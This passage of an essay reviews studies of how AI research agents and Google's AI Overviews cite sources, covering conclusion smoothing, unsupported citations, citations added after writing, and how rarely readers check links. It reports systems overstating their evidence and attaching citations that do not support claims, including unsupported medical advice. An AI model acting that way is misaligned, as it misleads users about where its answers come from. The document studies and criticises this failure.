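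To find such cases, Singha Roy and colleagues took research questions from four benchmarks and scored about 5,700 conclusions from the resulting reports:

1. A language model extracts the report's main conclusions.
2. For each conclusion, one agent goes through every document the report cites and collects supporting evidence. Another collects evidence that limits or contradicts the conclusion.
3. The software groups this evidence by topic, so that findings about the same part of the conclusion sit together.
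4. A judge model scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The paper treats 3 or more as materially smoothed and 4 or more as severely smoothed.

These are the results for the largest question set, with up to 65 reports per system. QUEST and DR Tulu are open research agents.

| System | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 28.9% | 3.2% |
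| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

DR Tulu's training rewards individual claims that the cited text supports, but the model evidently still overstates what its sources show together.

The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions and gave the same score to 58% of them, and the judge's score matched one person's on 56%. But that person gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge scored that high. Gemini also cites roughly two to five times as many documents as the OpenAI models, which gives the second agent more places to find an objection. That probably isn't the main reason for Gemini's score, because within each system, reports with more documents scored hardly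 any worse.

Would the models have written something different if they had read the pages? Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 write the reports again from the full text of the documents they had cited, with search switched off. They also tried adding an instruction to match each claim to the strength of the evidence. The figures are the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more:

| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
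|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with the instruction | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with the instruction | 12% | 25% |

This intervention suggests that reading the rest of the pages would have changed the models' conclusions, at least when the models were told to pay attention to limits. It doesn't show which document changed which conclusion.

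### Checking one citation at a time

Other audits do a simpler check of whether a cited page supports the sentence it is attached to. DeepTRACE tested the consumer products through their web pages, using browser scripts, because the companies' APIs didn't supply everything the audit needed. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to each product in August 2025 and used a judge model to compare every statement with every listed source. GPT-5's deep research mode cited a supporting source 79% of the time, compared with 72% for You.com's, 58% for Perplexity's and 31% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search.

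Some of these results are hard to reconcile. For Perplexity's deep research mode, the paper reports that the listed sources failed to support 97.5% of the relevant statements. Combined with the paper's other averages, that gives about one supported relevant statement in every six answers, but three or four accurate citations in each answer. Perhaps most of the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge classed as irrelevant. The judge's decisions about support also agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.62).

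Readers who only check that a citation opens a page on the right topic will miss most of these errors. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models in their own research agent and scored whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the stated facts. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases.

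Onweller and colleagues also found that more searching went with worse citations. When they raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of this drop may come from the scoring. Their software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which may be more than the citation was meant to cover. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes another benchmark, in which citation accuracy was much higher, at 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search.

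### Two audits of the same Google feature

Google's AI Overviews are summaries with links that appear above the ordinary search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tested them on trending searches, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested them on health questions.

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
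| Questions | 55,393 trending searches, March–April 2026 | 3,611 health questions, September 2026 |
| Share that produced an overview | 13.7% | 96.4% |
| Text checked | 98,020 claims | 12,175 cited statements |
| What counts as support | Any page cited in the overview backs the claim | A page cited for that statement backs it |
| Share supported | 89.0% | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |

Agnoli and colleagues attribute the gap to their harder questions and a different checking model. The difference in how the two audits define support may matter just as much. An overview that draws on eight pages but cites the wrong one for a claim would pass the first audit and fail the second.

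The estimate needed correcting because the checking model was stricter than people. It disagreed with human coders on 19 of 100 statements, and in 16 of those the coders found support that the model had missed. The corrected estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 69%, still far below 89%.

In one failure that human coders confirmed, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained it. Another fifth of all statements in the health overviews were factual claims with no citation, so readers had no link to check. Overviews for high-risk questions were the most likely to have no citations (17.6%, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions).

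Research systems also do badly at citing medical sources. In *VERICITE*, Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026) had four language models answer 500 biomedical questions using abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. When the models received three or five abstracts per question, an entailment model classified the cited abstract as supporting the sentence for 27–41% of citations. Ma and colleagues call this "faithfulness", but it measures whether the abstract supports the sentence. Supplying the right documents improved the answers but did not substantially improve the citations, so better search alone probably wouldn't fix the problem.

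### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

A system can add citations as it writes, or write the answer first and look for sources later. The second method is post-rationalization by design, but its citations can still score well in these audits.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared four methods of each kind on four datasets, nearly all with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. "Correctness" combines precision and recall, so it rewards citing the reference sources and citing little else. "Coverage" is the share of the reference sources that the response includes. These are the scores on two of the datasets:

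| Dataset | Measure | While writing | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | Correctness | 21% | 42% |
| ALCE | Coverage | 37% | 75% |
| FEVER (claims to verify) | Correctness | 94% | 75% |
| FEVER | Coverage | 27% | 74% |

Adding citations after writing was clearly better on the open questions. On FEVER, citing while writing looks more precise but less complete. However, the paper defines coverage almost the same way as recall, and a method with recall near 27% couldn't reach 94% correctness, so the FEVER figures may be unreliable. Human experts who checked samples from all the datasets found every claim properly supported in 78% of the responses with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing.

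For most high-stakes uses, Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is generated. That is sensible for someone who wants sources to read, but bad advice if the citations are meant to show where the answer came from.

### Trust and checking

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affect readers' trust. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the software cut them to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, depending on their group. The software found the citations by searching Google for the finished answer, so they had not influenced what ChatGPT wrote. For some participants, the software replaced the links with random ones from other people's questions.

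| Citations | Mean trust |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

One citation raised trust about as much as five. After adjusting for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Random citations raised it by 0.13 points, 0.27 less than relevant ones.

According to the paper's abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random. The evidence for that is thin, because the paper doesn't report a test of whether the 0.13 increase differs from zero. The closest comparison covers only answers whose random citations a participant had checked. These scored 7.55, slightly below answers without citations, and the difference wasn't significant. The regression also treats roughly 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so all the estimates are less precise than they look.

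In a study by Ding and colleagues, participants checked citations on about 10% of the answers that had any, where checking meant moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. They reported less trust in the answers they checked. This correlation most likely arises because people check answers they already doubt. A participant's ratings did not change significantly after a check, even when the citation was random.

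People open sources even less often in ordinary use. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) followed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 1% of visits to a results page with an AI Overview led to a click on a source cited in it. The true figure may be somewhat higher because the researchers collected the overviews in April and counted clicks on only the first three sources. When Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from the nine assistants, the click rate was about 12% for ChatGPT and lower for the rest. Most satisfaction scores were still above 4 out of 5.

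In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants reported reviewing sources more often than asking for confidence scores. Some interviewees suggested showing the relevant extract beside the answer. This would make it much easier to check whether the source supports the answer, but it would also make a citation that the system found after writing the answer look more convincing.

### When support is enough

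Suppose a parent reads that a child with a bumped head should stay awake, and the link leads to a reliable hospital page that gives this advice. It doesn't matter in practice to the parent whether the model read that page before answering. I don't think a source found afterwards is better evidence, because its agreement with the model's memory may not be independent. The system searched for a page that agreed, and the model may have learned the advice from the same page during training.

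Checking whether a page supports a claim has limits, even for this reader. The page may be wrong, and according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark checks every step from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source. A page may also support the claim while several others contradict it, as in the smoothed conclusions.

A larger problem is that hardly any readers open the cited links. The rest can be reassured by a citation only if they assume that the answer came from a real source. The audits don't test whether the source influenced the answer, because the company controls the search and outsiders can't rerun it with a page changed or removed.

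The health audit gives some reason to doubt the assumption. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Accuracy and completeness were essentially uncorrelated with the share of statements that the cited pages supported (rank correlation 0.01). Overviews that cited nothing scored 40.4%, and those with citations scored 39.2%. Gemini, the model behind the overviews, may have answered largely from memory, or written the answers first and found links later. The sources may also have lacked what the physicians were looking for. As the researchers say, their data can't separate these explanations. Doing so would require comparing the overviews with Gemini's answers without retrieval.

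The right repair depends on which explanation is correct. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google could have Gemini prefer academic and government sites. This could improve the answers if the pages shape them, but if Gemini answers from memory and adds links afterwards, it would improve the links but not the advice.

Someone also has to test whether an answer depends on a page to predict whether a correction to that page will reach the answer. When a hospital corrects a dose on its website, a support check can show only afterwards that an assistant is still giving the old dose.

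Outsiders can already run part of this test. Singha Roy and colleagues switched off search and supplied the documents themselves. With the same setup, a researcher could alter a fact in the documents and ask again, as Abbas and colleagues did with smaller models. The result would apply to the model with supplied documents, but the product might behave differently when it searches for itself. The companies could run the test on the product itself, since they decide what the search returns.
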